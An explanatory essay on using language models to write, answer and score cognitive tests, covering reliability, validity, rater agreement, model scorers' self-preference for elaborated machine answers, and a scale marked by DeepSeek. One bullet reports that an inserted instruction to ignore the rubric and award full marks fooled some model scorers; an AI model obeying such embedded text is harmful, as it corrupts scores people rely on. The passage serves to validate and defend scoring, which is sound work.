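# Language models as adaptive instruments for measuring cognition, and what happens when they measure themselves

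## The jobs a language model can do in a test

A test of cognition scores what an examinee does, and people interpret the score as a sign of an attribute such as memory, reasoning or creativity. Psychologists have built such tests for people for over a century. AI developers also build them, and call them benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer the questions in both kinds of test, and can also write the questions, choose which one to ask and mark the answers.

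The *examinee* is the person or AI system that the test measures. The *instrument* is everything that turns the examinee's behaviour into a score: the questions (*items*), the rule for selecting them, the *scorer* who assigns the marks, and the scorer's instructions. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "test", which is just the questions, because two scorers can give the same answer different marks.

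### One item, from writing to score

For decades, creativity researchers have asked people to list as many unusual uses for a brick as they can. The question belongs to the Alternative Uses Task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford published in 1967. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022) gives a paperweight and a way to break a window as sample answers. Getting from the idea for this question to a final score involves five jobs: writing the item, setting its difficulty, choosing the next item, answering, and scoring.

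Even writing this item involves choices. Participants in *The rhythmic mind*, a study of music tempo and creativity, had three minutes to think of "creative and unusual" uses. In *The Relation between Gray Matter Morphology and Divergent Thinking*, a brain-imaging study, they had four minutes, and the uses had to be appropriate as well as original. Those are arguably two different items, because the extra minute leaves room for more ideas and the word "appropriate" probably discourages silly ones. A model in this job can supply new wordings, or new objects once everybody has already been tested with the brick.

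Another job is estimating an item's difficulty, such as whether it is harder to find uses for a brick than for a knife. The item's author can guess, but the traditional method is a pilot study, in which many people, called the *calibration sample*, answer the item before anyone relies on it. Their answers set the item's estimated difficulty for everyone who takes it later. A model can replace the calibration sample by predicting difficulty from the item's wording or by generating answers that imitate people's.

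Often every examinee gets the same items, so nothing has to choose the next one. *Creativity across the lifespan*, a study of ageing and dementia, gave everyone a can, a paperclip and a brick. In an *adaptive test*, earlier answers determine what comes next, so a strong examinee soon stops seeing easy items. Usually a formula based on item response theory (IRT) chooses each item from an *item bank*, a stock of items with known difficulty. IRT is a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a correct answer to the examinee's ability and the item's properties. A language model can also choose the next item, for instance by writing a follow-up question based on the last answer.

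One job is answering the test questions. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared 240 people, who produced 1,739 uses for a brick, with 66 language models, which gave ten uses each. It also had one model, GPT-5-mini, simulate a pool of participants on the brick and knife items. Each simulated participant gave exactly as many uses as the person it was matched with. This matching matters because a model doesn't get tired and could otherwise outscore people just by listing more uses.

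Finally the paperweight needs a mark, and there are several to choose from:

- *Fluency* counts valid uses, so the paperweight is worth one point.
- *Flexibility* counts kinds of use. The rater in the brain-imaging study sorted every answer into one of 35 predefined categories. An examinee who lists a paperweight, a doorstop and a bookend has three ideas but perhaps only one category, because all three hold something in place.
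- *Originality* can be a rater's judgement, typically from 1 to 5. It can also be a count. Under the rule in *The rhythmic mind*, a use scores 0 if more than 5% of the sample gave it, 1 if 2–5% did, and 2 if fewer than 2% did.

In a sample of 240 people, that last rule gives no points to a use that thirteen or more of them mention, and the full two points to a use that four or fewer mention. Nobody has to judge the answers, but the score depends on who else took the test. In a sample of 66 models, a use scores zero if only four of them mention it.

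### Why models got these jobs

Human raters can do the scoring well, but it takes a lot of work. The rater in the brain-imaging study trained until agreement with other raters on originality reached 0.91, where 1 is perfect. In *Creativity across the lifespan*, three raters marked every idea for creativity, and their consistency was 0.88 for the can, 0.82 for the paperclip and 0.75 for the brick. Three people marking all 1,739 brick uses from the 240 participants above would have had to make 5,217 judgements for that one item.

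Researchers were trying to automate marking before language models could do it. The software SemDis measures how far a response is in meaning from the object, on the theory that remote ideas are more creative. Its scores correlate with expert ratings but are only a proxy for them. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) describes language models as a newer possible way around the limits of human raters. They are attractive because they can follow written instructions to mark an open answer in seconds.

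The alternative is to avoid open answers and use fixed items with an answer key. This takes little effort, and most AI benchmarks began this way, but answer keys can also be wrong. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems in which about 8.8% of the items contain errors. In one case, the key accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second among eleven models.

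Fixed items also become less useful over time. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: models improve quickly, and test items leak into their training data, so a model may reproduce an answer from memory. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new items, each with a difficulty estimate. The pilot studies that traditionally provide these estimates are expensive, and they are slow when developers may update their AI systems every week. This is much of the reason for having models write items and estimate their difficulty as well as score the answers.

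In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress that when testing people, a model can hold a conversation, whereas a questionnaire gives everyone the same items. They still conclude that models can't yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement when the stakes are high.

### Construct, reliability, validity

The *construct* is the attribute that the test's makers want to measure. For the brick item it is divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which roughly 22% had no definition of their construct.

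*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) treats *reliability* as the extent to which scores agree across replications of a measurement procedure. The hard part is deciding what counts as a replication. One could repeat the brick item next week (test–retest reliability), reword it without changing its meaning (parallel forms), compare it with other items for the same construct (internal consistency), or give the answers to another rater. An instrument can be reliable in one of these ways but not in the others.

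Low reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with any outside criterion. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the standard rule that the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling is √0.40, about 0.63, even if the criterion is free of error. For the three raters' brick marks, it would be √0.75, about 0.87. That figure is too high, because the 0.75 reflects only disagreement among raters and leaves out day-to-day variation in the examinee's performance.

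High reliability, on the other hand, proves rather little. Suppose a model scores the brick answers at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. Suppose also that it marks down anything violent, including the broken window. It will give nearly the same marks next week, and they will still be partly marks for good manners. (If the provider updates the model in the meantime, even the repeatability may go. This is *drift*, a change in the instrument that moves the scores although the examinee has stayed the same.)

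*Validity* is whether a score means what its users take it to mean. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by the psychometrician Messick, describes two ways a test can fail at this. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct. For example, asking for uses of one brick can hardly cover all of divergent thinking. It can also measure something outside the construct, as happened in the ageing study, where the total creativity score added up the marks for every idea. Under that rule, twenty dull uses at one mark each beat three brilliant ones at five. The total correlated so highly with fluency that the researchers saw no support for treating it as a separate quality.

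Messick also warned that material some examinees already know, such as a familiar reading passage, raises their scores for reasons unrelated to the construct. A language model trained on hundreds of published brick answers is in much the same position.

### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists agree that validity matters most in testing but disagree about what it is. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* follow this view. According to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), NCME produced them jointly with two other American associations, one for education researchers and one for psychologists. Under the *Standards*, a test developer states what the scores are supposed to mean and how they are meant to be used, then builds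 an argument for that interpretation. The evidence can come from five sources: the content of the items, the processes examinees use to respond, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test and the world, whether or not anybody has collected evidence for it. Correlations may help to establish that fact, but they don't make a test valid.

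The two accounts would rarely lead to different conclusions about a thermometer, but they do when somebody ascribes a human construct to a language model. Say a model agrees with the questionnaire item "I worry about the future". On the *Standards*' account, the evidence that this item measures anxiety in people doesn't carry over to the model, because the score could mean something different for a different examinee. Someone has to make the argument again, and how much evidence it needs depends on the claim. The claim that the model endorses statements of worry under this prompt needs little beyond reliability, while the claim that the model is anxious needs support from all five sources of evidence, including some account of how the model produced its answer.

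The causal account doesn't allow for such degrees. Either the model has a state of anxiety that affects its answers, or the questionnaire doesn't measure anxiety in it, however good the statistics look. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a persisting self and bodily consequences of threat, and that nobody has established that current models have these. A supporter of the causal account would want researchers to find the supposed state inside the model, change it, and see whether the score changes.

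Working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information briefly, is a less emotive case and may be a more instructive one. In a common test, people repeat longer and longer strings of digits until they fail, and psychologists interpret the length at which they fail as the size of a limited store. A language model can do the same task with the digits still in its context window, the text available to it at each step, so its long span might reflect only its access to the digits. On the argument account, the response-process evidence is missing, although the score could still support a more modest interpretation, such as accuracy at copying digits from a prompt. On the causal account, the question is whether the model has a limited store whose size varies and causes the score to vary, which researchers could at least look for.

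The causal account is clear about what would make a claim true but gives much less guidance on how to find out whether it is. The argument account provides a procedure, but a language model can satisfy parts of it for the wrong reasons. People who write about worry also write about bad sleep, so a model trained on their text may reproduce the human correlation between a worry scale and a sleep scale even if it has no anxiety. Lin uses both accounts and holds that evidence on response processes has to meet the causal requirement. Lin also recommends "computational analogs", which are constructs redefined for machines. An analog of anxiety might be an increase in expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation in the output. Researchers can check a claim about this analog, but it is no longer a claim that the model is anxious.

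### When one model has several jobs

When a model scores people's suggested uses for a brick, the attribute of interest lies in the people, and good agreement between the model's marks and those of human raters is strong evidence that the scoring is valid. When the model is the examinee, the attribute (if there is one) lies in the model, and agreement with raters is much weaker evidence. ChatGPT might recognise an original use for a brick without being original itself. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it a category error to support a claim about a model with evidence that only validates it as a tool.

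*Role overlap* means that one model, or models from one family, does two or more jobs in the same test. This makes the comparison with something outside the model harder, and what is in doubt depends on which jobs overlap.

| Jobs that one model does | In the brick test | Inference at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and answers | It invents new objects, then lists uses for them | A high score means general ability, and not just items that suit this model |
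| Answers and scores | It lists uses, then rates their originality | A higher mark means a better answer, and not *self-preference*, a scorer's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones from others |
| Sets difficulty and answers | Its own attempts determine which objects count as hard | "Hard" means hard for the intended examinees, so that ability scores are comparable across them |
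| All five | It runs the whole test on itself | The score is evidence of anything beyond the model's agreement with itself |

A test designed with overlap between jobs may still produce sound scores. When a model marks its own multiple-choice answers against a fixed key, there is little room for favouritism. Open answers leave much more room, and using a sister model as the scorer may remove less of the overlap than it seems to, because the two models can share training data.

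In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, ChatGPT-4o wrote ideas for the Alternative Uses Task, then scored the originality of its own ideas and of ideas written by people. Human raters and two specialised scoring systems, OCSAI and CLAUS, scored both sets too. By comparing these scores, researchers can begin to distinguish a model that writes more original ideas from one that gives its own ideas higher marks.

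## Scoring people's open answers with a model

Scoring people's open answers is the best-supported use of language models in measuring cognition, mainly because researchers can compare a model's scores with those human raters give the same answers. Researchers have done this with creative ideas, retold stories, exam essays and psychiatrists' notes, using nearly the same procedure each time.

### From a rubric to a score

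Scoring open answers with a model starts with a rubric, the written rule for what earns which mark. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 mark uses for everyday objects from 10 to 50, with a prompt that defined a creative use as both novel and effective. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a rubric for rating depression. Their first prompt didn't cover patients who had been depressed for weeks but were now improving, so they told the model to go by the patient's current state. They made this change using 70 practice notes, then tested the prompt on 77 new ones. Testing on new notes matters because a prompt tuned on the test notes will look better than it is.

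Next, at least two people trained on the rubric mark the same answers without conferring. Three psychiatrists did this for the depression notes. On 10 of the 70 practice notes, at least two psychiatrists' marks differed by two or more points, and the three met to discuss these notes before marking the test notes separately.

The researcher then has to choose between a prompted and a fine-tuned model as the scorer. A *prompted* model gets the rubric and the answer and writes a mark, either with no examples (*zero-shot*) or with a few marked examples in the prompt (*few-shot*). A *fine-tuned* model is trained further on answers that people have marked, so that it predicts a human mark. OCSAI was trained on about 27,000 marked alternate uses, and CLAUS was trained on more than 136,000 in twelve languages.

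A *text embedding* model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The angle between two vectors measures how different the meanings are. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* gives the example of using a shovel to throw tennis balls for a dog. The vectors for the object and the suggested use are 68 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.37, and subtracting it from one gives a distance of 0.63. The model doesn't give marks or use a rubric, so researchers have to argue separately that this distance measures originality as the rubric defines it.

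The choice of model matters even among prompted models. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use when judging creativity. On average, the models rated only 17 as important. They kept all the standards related to novelty and dropped most of those related to context, such as brand and fashion. The same models then scored 1,103 ideas from 293 people. The correlation between each model's scores and the average of three trained raters ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Models with broader standards agreed more closely with the raters, although six models is a small sample.

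Finally the researcher compares the two sets of marks, first overall and then group by group, because good overall agreement can hide a group that the model marks wrongly. The groups needn't be demographic. GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists didn't differ significantly by patients' age, sex or race, but it was 0.72 for notes below the median length of 1,007 words and 0.92 for the rest. (With 27 notes from patients of colour and 50 from white patients, the study could easily have missed a modest racial difference.)

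### What the agreement figures mean

The obvious measure is the percentage of answers that get the same mark from both raters, but this can be high by luck. Two raters who each give a 2 to a random 90% of the answers will agree at least 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and *weighted kappa* also treats a near miss as better than a bad one. It gives every pair of marks a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and compares the average penalty with the average that chance would produce:

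κ = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ chance penalty)

A common choice is to square the distance, so that a one-point disagreement carries a penalty of 1 and a two-point disagreement a penalty of 4. Suppose two raters mark 100 notes. They agree on 60, differ by one point on 35 and differ by two on 5. The total penalty is 35 + 20 = 55, or 0.55 per note. If pairing their marks at random would give 2.75 per note, kappa is 1 − 0.55/2.75 = 0.80. By convention, 0.6 to 0.8 counts as substantial agreement and anything above that as excellent. If all the patients were about equally ill, the chance penalty might be only 1.1 per note, and the same disagreements would give a kappa of 0.50. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from different samples.

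The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = answer variance ÷ (answer variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Some raters are stricter than others, which produces rater variance. The ICC for *absolute agreement* includes this variance, while the ICC for *consistency* leaves it out, so a rater who is always one point too strict doesn't lower it. An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several, which is more reliable. Saretzki and colleagues report ICCs from 0.79 to 0.90 for averages of three raters, equivalent to only about 0.55 to 0.75 for a single rater. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, complain that most studies of creativity scoring don't report which form they used.

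Researchers usually judge a model's scores against the agreement between human raters because nobody can directly measure the true originality of an idea or the true severity of an illness. The best available substitute is the judgement of competent people, who disagree with each other. If two psychiatrists reach a kappa of 0.77 with each other, a model that reached 0.95 with one of them would have to be reproducing that psychiatrist's quirks. It makes sense to test whether the model agrees with a person as closely as another person does, using the same answers and the same statistic.

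A model that only matches human raters may not have shown much, because the raters can disagree with each other. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, which compared people and chatbots on the Alternative Uses Task, trained raters had low overall agreement even though they didn't know where the answers came from.

### Three comparisons with human raters

Memory researchers often score free recall by hand, checking which of a story's events a person mentioned. Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, tried to automate this with embeddings. Twenty young adults read three stories of about 1,500 words each from Trevor Noah's memoir and retold each one aloud right after reading it. GPT-4 divided the stories and the retellings into events, and an embedding model turned each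 event into a vector. For every event in a story, the program found the most similar event in the retelling and used that similarity as the recall score. Two research assistants separately rated, from 0 to 10, how well the retellings covered the gist of each event.

To compare the two, the researchers split the participants at random into halves, correlated the automated scores with the human ones in one half, and repeated this 10,000 times. The resulting split-half consistency was 0.52 for two of the embedding models, 0.62 for a third and 0.64 for OpenAI's. (A recording error had cost them the retellings of two participants and one story from another.)

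These figures are probably too high because they include the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates how reliable a test would be at twice its length. Halving the number of participants makes a correlation noisier but doesn't lower it on average, so no correction was needed. Without it, the figures are roughly 0.35 to 0.47, which fits much better with the regression coefficients of 0.36 to 0.52 in the same paper. Panela and colleagues also don't report how well the two assistants agreed with each other, so it's hard to say whether 0.47 is poor or about what a second person would achieve.

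For the much larger German study of alternate uses, Saretzki and colleagues pooled eight datasets with 2,320 participants, 15 objects and 49,391 answers. The correlation with the average human mark was 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for CLAUS. Translating the answers into English first didn't help much, and it lowered OCSAI's correlation to 0.60.

This is lower than the human ICCs of 0.79 to 0.90, but those ICCs are for averages of three raters. If the raters are interchangeable, one more person would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.66 in the dataset with the lowest ICC and 0.82 in the one with the highest. So OCSAI agrees with the human raters roughly as well as one extra person would in the dataset with the lowest ICC. Saretzki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by treating each model as an additional rater in the five datasets that had at least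 three raters. OCSAI was the weakest rater in one of them and the best in two.

The averages also leave out a lot of variation between objects. GPT-4's correlation with the human marks was 0.84 for a pen in one dataset and 0.20 for car tyres in another, so a scorer that does well on pens may do poorly on tyres.

The depression study measures a clinical state rather than cognition, but it uses the same procedure. The psychiatrists and the models rated each note from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists was 0.77 to 0.78. Zero-shot GPT-4o reached 0.83 with the psychiatrist it matched best, but other pairings of GPT-4o with a psychiatrist were as low as 0.70. Adding six rated examples to the prompt did not improve agreement. Llama 4, an open-weight model, reached only 0.50 to 0.68.

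Li and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.85 between GPT-4o and the average of the three psychiatrists. That isn't comparable with the 0.77, because an average is steadier than any one rater and so easier to agree with. GPT-4o seems to have agreed with a psychiatrist about as well as another psychiatrist did, on notes from one hospital system. It rated 22 notes as more severe than the average human rating and 9 as less severe. The three psychiatrists were coauthors who knew the purpose of the study, which is common in this kind of work but not ideal.

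### Why high agreement is not enough

The psychiatrists and GPT-4o all worked from the same notes, without seeing the patient. If a note left out something important, all the ratings would miss it, and the agreement between them would still be excellent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these ratings would compare with those of a psychiatrist who had examined the patient.

Human raters can also share a bias that the model lacks. In another experiment, with 1,195 participants, Lyu and colleagues presented products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter either alone or with information about their social, market and reputational context. The extra information changed people's creativity ratings significantly but hardly changed the models'. Whether this counts against the models depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If it is the creativity of the idea, a prestigious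 brand should be irrelevant, and the models agree less with people because they correctly ignore it. Fine-tuning a model on such ratings would teach it the bias and increase its agreement with human raters.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores are consistently higher or lower than the raters'. If a model gives every answer exactly one point more than the raters do, the correlation is still 1. Saretzki and colleagues noticed that OCSAI gave consistently lower marks for the brick and the knife than for other objects. They could adjust for this because they analysed each object separately. A researcher who compared the scores of one group given the brick and another given a shoe might wrongly conclude that the brick group was less creative.

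The shift may also vary along the scale. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark essays from three standardised tests. On two of them, the GRE and Praxis, its median mark was one point above the human mark for essays that people scored 1, 2 or 3, and one point below it for essays they scored 6. A one-point error could matter a great deal to a candidate near the pass mark. The weighted kappas with human raters, 0.76 and 0.67, don't show this pattern. An older scoring engine, built from hand-designed features of writing, reached 0.88 and 0.84 on the same tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with human ratings doesn't make a model interchangeable with a rater, and that current evidence doesn't support using automated creativity scores to judge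 individuals.

### When the answers come from a machine

Suppose people name a use in three words and a chatbot adds a sentence of description. A scorer that gives longer answers higher scores may still rate human answers accurately, but overrate nearly everything the chatbot writes. Validation on human answers couldn't have revealed this problem, because those answers vary little in length.

Something like this seems to have happened in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration*, which took 4,813 suggested uses for a shoe and a fork, along with their human marks, from *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). Eighty-one Italian students had produced 1,265 of the uses, and ChatGPT-4o the other 3,548. OCSAI's marks correlated at 0.59 with the human marks on the students' answers, but only at 0.28 once ChatGPT's answers were included.

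The researchers then cut every answer down to its core idea and had the three automatic scorers score the shortened versions. In an example from earlier work, a paragraph about filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake becomes "Portable Zen Garden". The table gives mean originality on a scale of 1 to 5, with full answers before the arrow and core ideas after it. For each scorer, the more original half is the half of the students it scored higher.

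| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More original half of students | Less original half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.70 → 2.80 | 2.62 → 2.46 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 3.09 → 3.10 | 2.96 → 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 → 2.06 | 3.07 → 2.78 | 2.37 → 2.04 |

All three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT first when they scored the full answers, but the human raters did not. When the automatic scorers scored the core ideas, they ranked the more original students first, though the difference wasn't quite significant for OCSAI. The marks ChatGPT-4o gave its own ideas fell by 1.43 points. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for machine ideas was a preference for elaboration. CLAUS's ranking of the full answers also supports this. CLAUS is built on a different model (XLM-RoBERTa), so a bias towards related models doesn't obviously explain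 why it favoured ChatGPT.

The reversal is less complete than it looks, however, because the better half of any group, chosen by the same scores, has an advantage over an unselected group. When all the students are included, OCSAI still scores ChatGPT's core ideas higher, CLAUS scores the two about equally, and only ChatGPT-4o scores the students' ideas clearly higher. An earlier study by Arora and colleagues also found that OCSAI scored machine ideas higher even after trimming.

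The human marks are also a weak standard for comparison here. The two raters agreed very well (an ICC of 0.93), but 94% of the marks were a 2, so the human ranking depends on differences of about a tenth of a point. The raters never marked the core ideas, so trimming may have removed some originality along with the padding.

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) asked models for 100 uses of an object, told them to include "brief but clear descriptions", and scored the results with the OpenScoring service, which also hosts OCSAI. If the scorer rewards description, this instruction may have raised the models' scores.

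Results for stories are similar. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, then had people and a model judge rate them without knowing who wrote which. People rated the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The model judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities in the survey, including surprise, value and authenticity. On six of the qualities, including creativity, it gave every machine story a perfect 5.

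The model judge agreed only weakly with human raters, even on stories written by people. The rank correlation between them was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of any quality. Elaboration was also the quality most closely correlated with the model's own creativity scores. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159 between model scores and human reviewers' scores.

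The evidence that model scorers prefer AI work is mixed. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, AI assessors gave human and AI stories similar marks for originality but rated the AI stories as more appropriate. Human assessors gave human stories higher marks for originality, so they may have had a preference of their own. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* found that human raters ranked visual artists' images first and the least guided AI images last, and that GPT-4o, given the same task, didn't reproduce this pattern. The 2025 and 2026 studies show that model scorers often favour machine-written work, but how much depends on which quality they are marking and how the answers are written.

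A scoring rule can also fail to transfer from people to models without favouring any style. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten words that are as different in meaning as possible, and the lists are scored using embeddings. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' scores with those of 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but not higher than the average of the top half. However, 70% of its lists contained the word "microscope", and over 90% of GPT-4-turbo's contained "ocean". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. Each list is scored separately, which is reasonable when each person takes the test once, but it means that repetition across hundreds of lists from one model doesn't affect the score.

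### What else a generative scorer has to show

Human ratings already need the kinds of evidence that the *Standards* list, and testers also have to show that the raters were suitable and well trained. Casabianca and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation ETS, argue that a generative scorer needs more than this. Nobody can trace how it gets from an answer to a mark, and unless someone has fine-tuned it on human marks, nothing in its construction ties it to them. They ask for several additions:

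- Reasons for choosing this model, ideally from trials of several, and a record of the exact prompt, any examples in it and any fine-tuning.
- Agreement with human marks at the start and continued checks in use, including whether the model gives the same answer the same mark on another day.
- Expert review of answers at every score level, since an average can hide trouble at the ends of the scale.
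- Expert review of the model's written reasons for its marks. These can expose a misreading of the rubric, but they are more text from the same model and may not describe what actually produced the mark.
- Tests with odd answers, such as off-topic text or an instruction to ignore the rubric and award full marks. Casabianca and colleagues tried that instruction on several models, and on some it worked.
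- Information about the model's training data and known biases, along with comparisons of human and model marks for each group of test takers.

This list is for exams that people take. If some of the examinees are models, human raters also need to mark a sample of machine answers without knowing their origin. The sample should include short and long versions of the same ideas, and the raters' marks need to vary enough to separate good answers from bad ones. The scoring model has to agree with the raters on the machine answers alone, and it mustn't score them higher than the raters do. The same sample can also help correct the model's scores.

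## Testing a multi-item scale that a model fills in

When there are no human marks to compare with, researchers often check whether a scorer's marks agree with one another. Psychologists have long done this with questionnaires. If six questions are all about worry, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the rest, and if they don't, the questions are flawed. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, applied this method to a scale on which a language model gives every mark. They recorded their failures in unusual detail, enough to show which problems the method can and can't catch.

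### From one answer to 54 marks

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) proposes the MAAC scale to measure how AI systems think, not only whether they get the right answer. Three of its nine dimensions (Cognitive Load, Knowledge Transfer and Memory Integration) draw on research into human memory and learning. The other six are Complexity Handling, Content Quality, Hallucination Control, Process-Outcome Alignment (whether a system's reasoning fits its conclusions), Processing Efficiency and Tool Execution.

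An AI system first answers a written decision scenario, such as a business planning problem. DeepSeek-Chat V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then reads the scenario and the answer and scores the answer on one dimension at a time. For each dimension it gives six marks from 1 to 5, with quoted evidence, its reasoning and a confidence rating. The dimension score is the average of the six marks. For Hallucination Control, for instance, DeepSeek marks whether the answer expresses uncertainty where it should, qualifies its claims, is free of contradictions and separates speculation from fact.

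DeepSeek also wrote about a quarter of the scenarios in this test's pool (1,070 of 4,238, by DeepSeek-Chat V3). The pool comes from *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026). The template for writing a scenario also had a field for the cognitive dimensions the scenario should test. The authors acknowledge that the scenarios are therefore not fully independent of the scale.

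### Alphas near zero

*Cronbach's alpha* summarises how strongly a set of items agree. If the items all vary about equally, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

α = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated and approaches 1 as they become interchangeable. It is negative when the items are negatively correlated on average. The usual minimum is 0.70, which even weakly correlated items can reach. Six items need an average correlation of 0.28, and twenty need about 0.10.

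In the first batch of 599 answers, alpha was 0.903 for Knowledge Transfer but 0.026 for Hallucination Control and 0.008 for Complexity Handling. The authors attributed the near-zero values to malformed output, in which DeepSeek had left out some items and added others that weren't on the scale. After they forced its output into a fixed format, the next 300 answers had no format errors. In a later set of 594 answers, the two low-scoring dimensions had alphas slightly above 0.5.

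This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the paper lists the same nine alphas, to three decimals, for the malformed batch of 599 and for the clean batch of 300. If the near-zero values came from the clean batch, malformed output can't have caused them.

### Rewriting the items

With the format fixed, Cognitive Load was the worst dimension, with an alpha of −0.152. The authors rewrote items, had DeepSeek mark a fresh set of about 2,200 answers, and looked for items that still didn't fit. They used *factor analysis*, which assumes that one unobserved quantity, the factor, lies behind all six marks. An item's *loading* is how strongly it relates to that factor. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The authors reconsidered any item with a loading below 0.40.

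After five rounds, the alpha for Cognitive Load rose to 0.765. The items were now consistent with each other, but they probably didn't measure cognitive load. Doleh and Chinnam define it as how performance degrades as tasks become longer and more demanding, and propose measuring it with degradation curves. Six marks on a single answer can't show degradation, and at best show whether the answer looks well organised for its task.

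Tool Execution had a different problem. DeepSeek marked the AI systems down for not using tools, even though they had none in the condition the authors used. The authors rewrote the items to remove this penalty, and the mean rose from 3.02 to 4.78. The new items were fairer, but nearly every answer scored close to full marks. The authors haven't yet run the matched comparison with systems that do have tools, so nobody knows whether the new items can distinguish good tool use from bad.

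The paper reports an alpha of 0.758 for Tool Execution before the repair, comfortably above the minimum. The six marks were consistent enough with one another even though the measure was plainly unfair. Reading DeepSeek's output and comparing conditions revealed the fault.

They sorted the faults they found into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling or floor compression | Nearly all answers get the same mark | An efficiency item about redundancy, which improved with finer grading |
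| Construct drift | The items move away from the intended attribute | Cognitive Load as a whole |
| Proxy-formula failure | The prompt asks for a precise-looking ratio of things the scorer can't reliably count | Two Knowledge Transfer items |
| Condition confounding | The mark depends on the test conditions | Tool Execution |
| Fundamental construct mismatch | The item concerns a different behaviour | The sixth Hallucination Control item |

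All five are faults in the items. The study had only one scorer, so it could not detect a fault common to all of that scorer's marks.

The authors couldn't fully repair the sixth Hallucination Control item. For a time it measured how well an answer attributed its claims to sources, while the other five were mostly about expressing uncertainty. Its loading was 0.169 in version 4.5 and −0.074 after a redesign in version 4.6. Among the complex scenarios, answers with higher marks for sources tended to have lower marks for signalling uncertainty (a correlation of −0.218). The authors reasonably concluded that citing sources is a different skill. But an answer can cite its sources and still be overconfident, so a scorer can be correct to give it a high mark on one item and a low mark on another. Repeatedly rewriting items until they agree will tend to remove such disagreements, whether they come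 from bad items or from real differences between answers.

### The final version

DeepSeek marked 1,774 answers with version 4.7. All nine alphas passed, ranging from 0.770 to 0.922. Of the 54 items, 53 had loadings of at least 0.40, and the sixth Hallucination Control item had a loading of 0.315.

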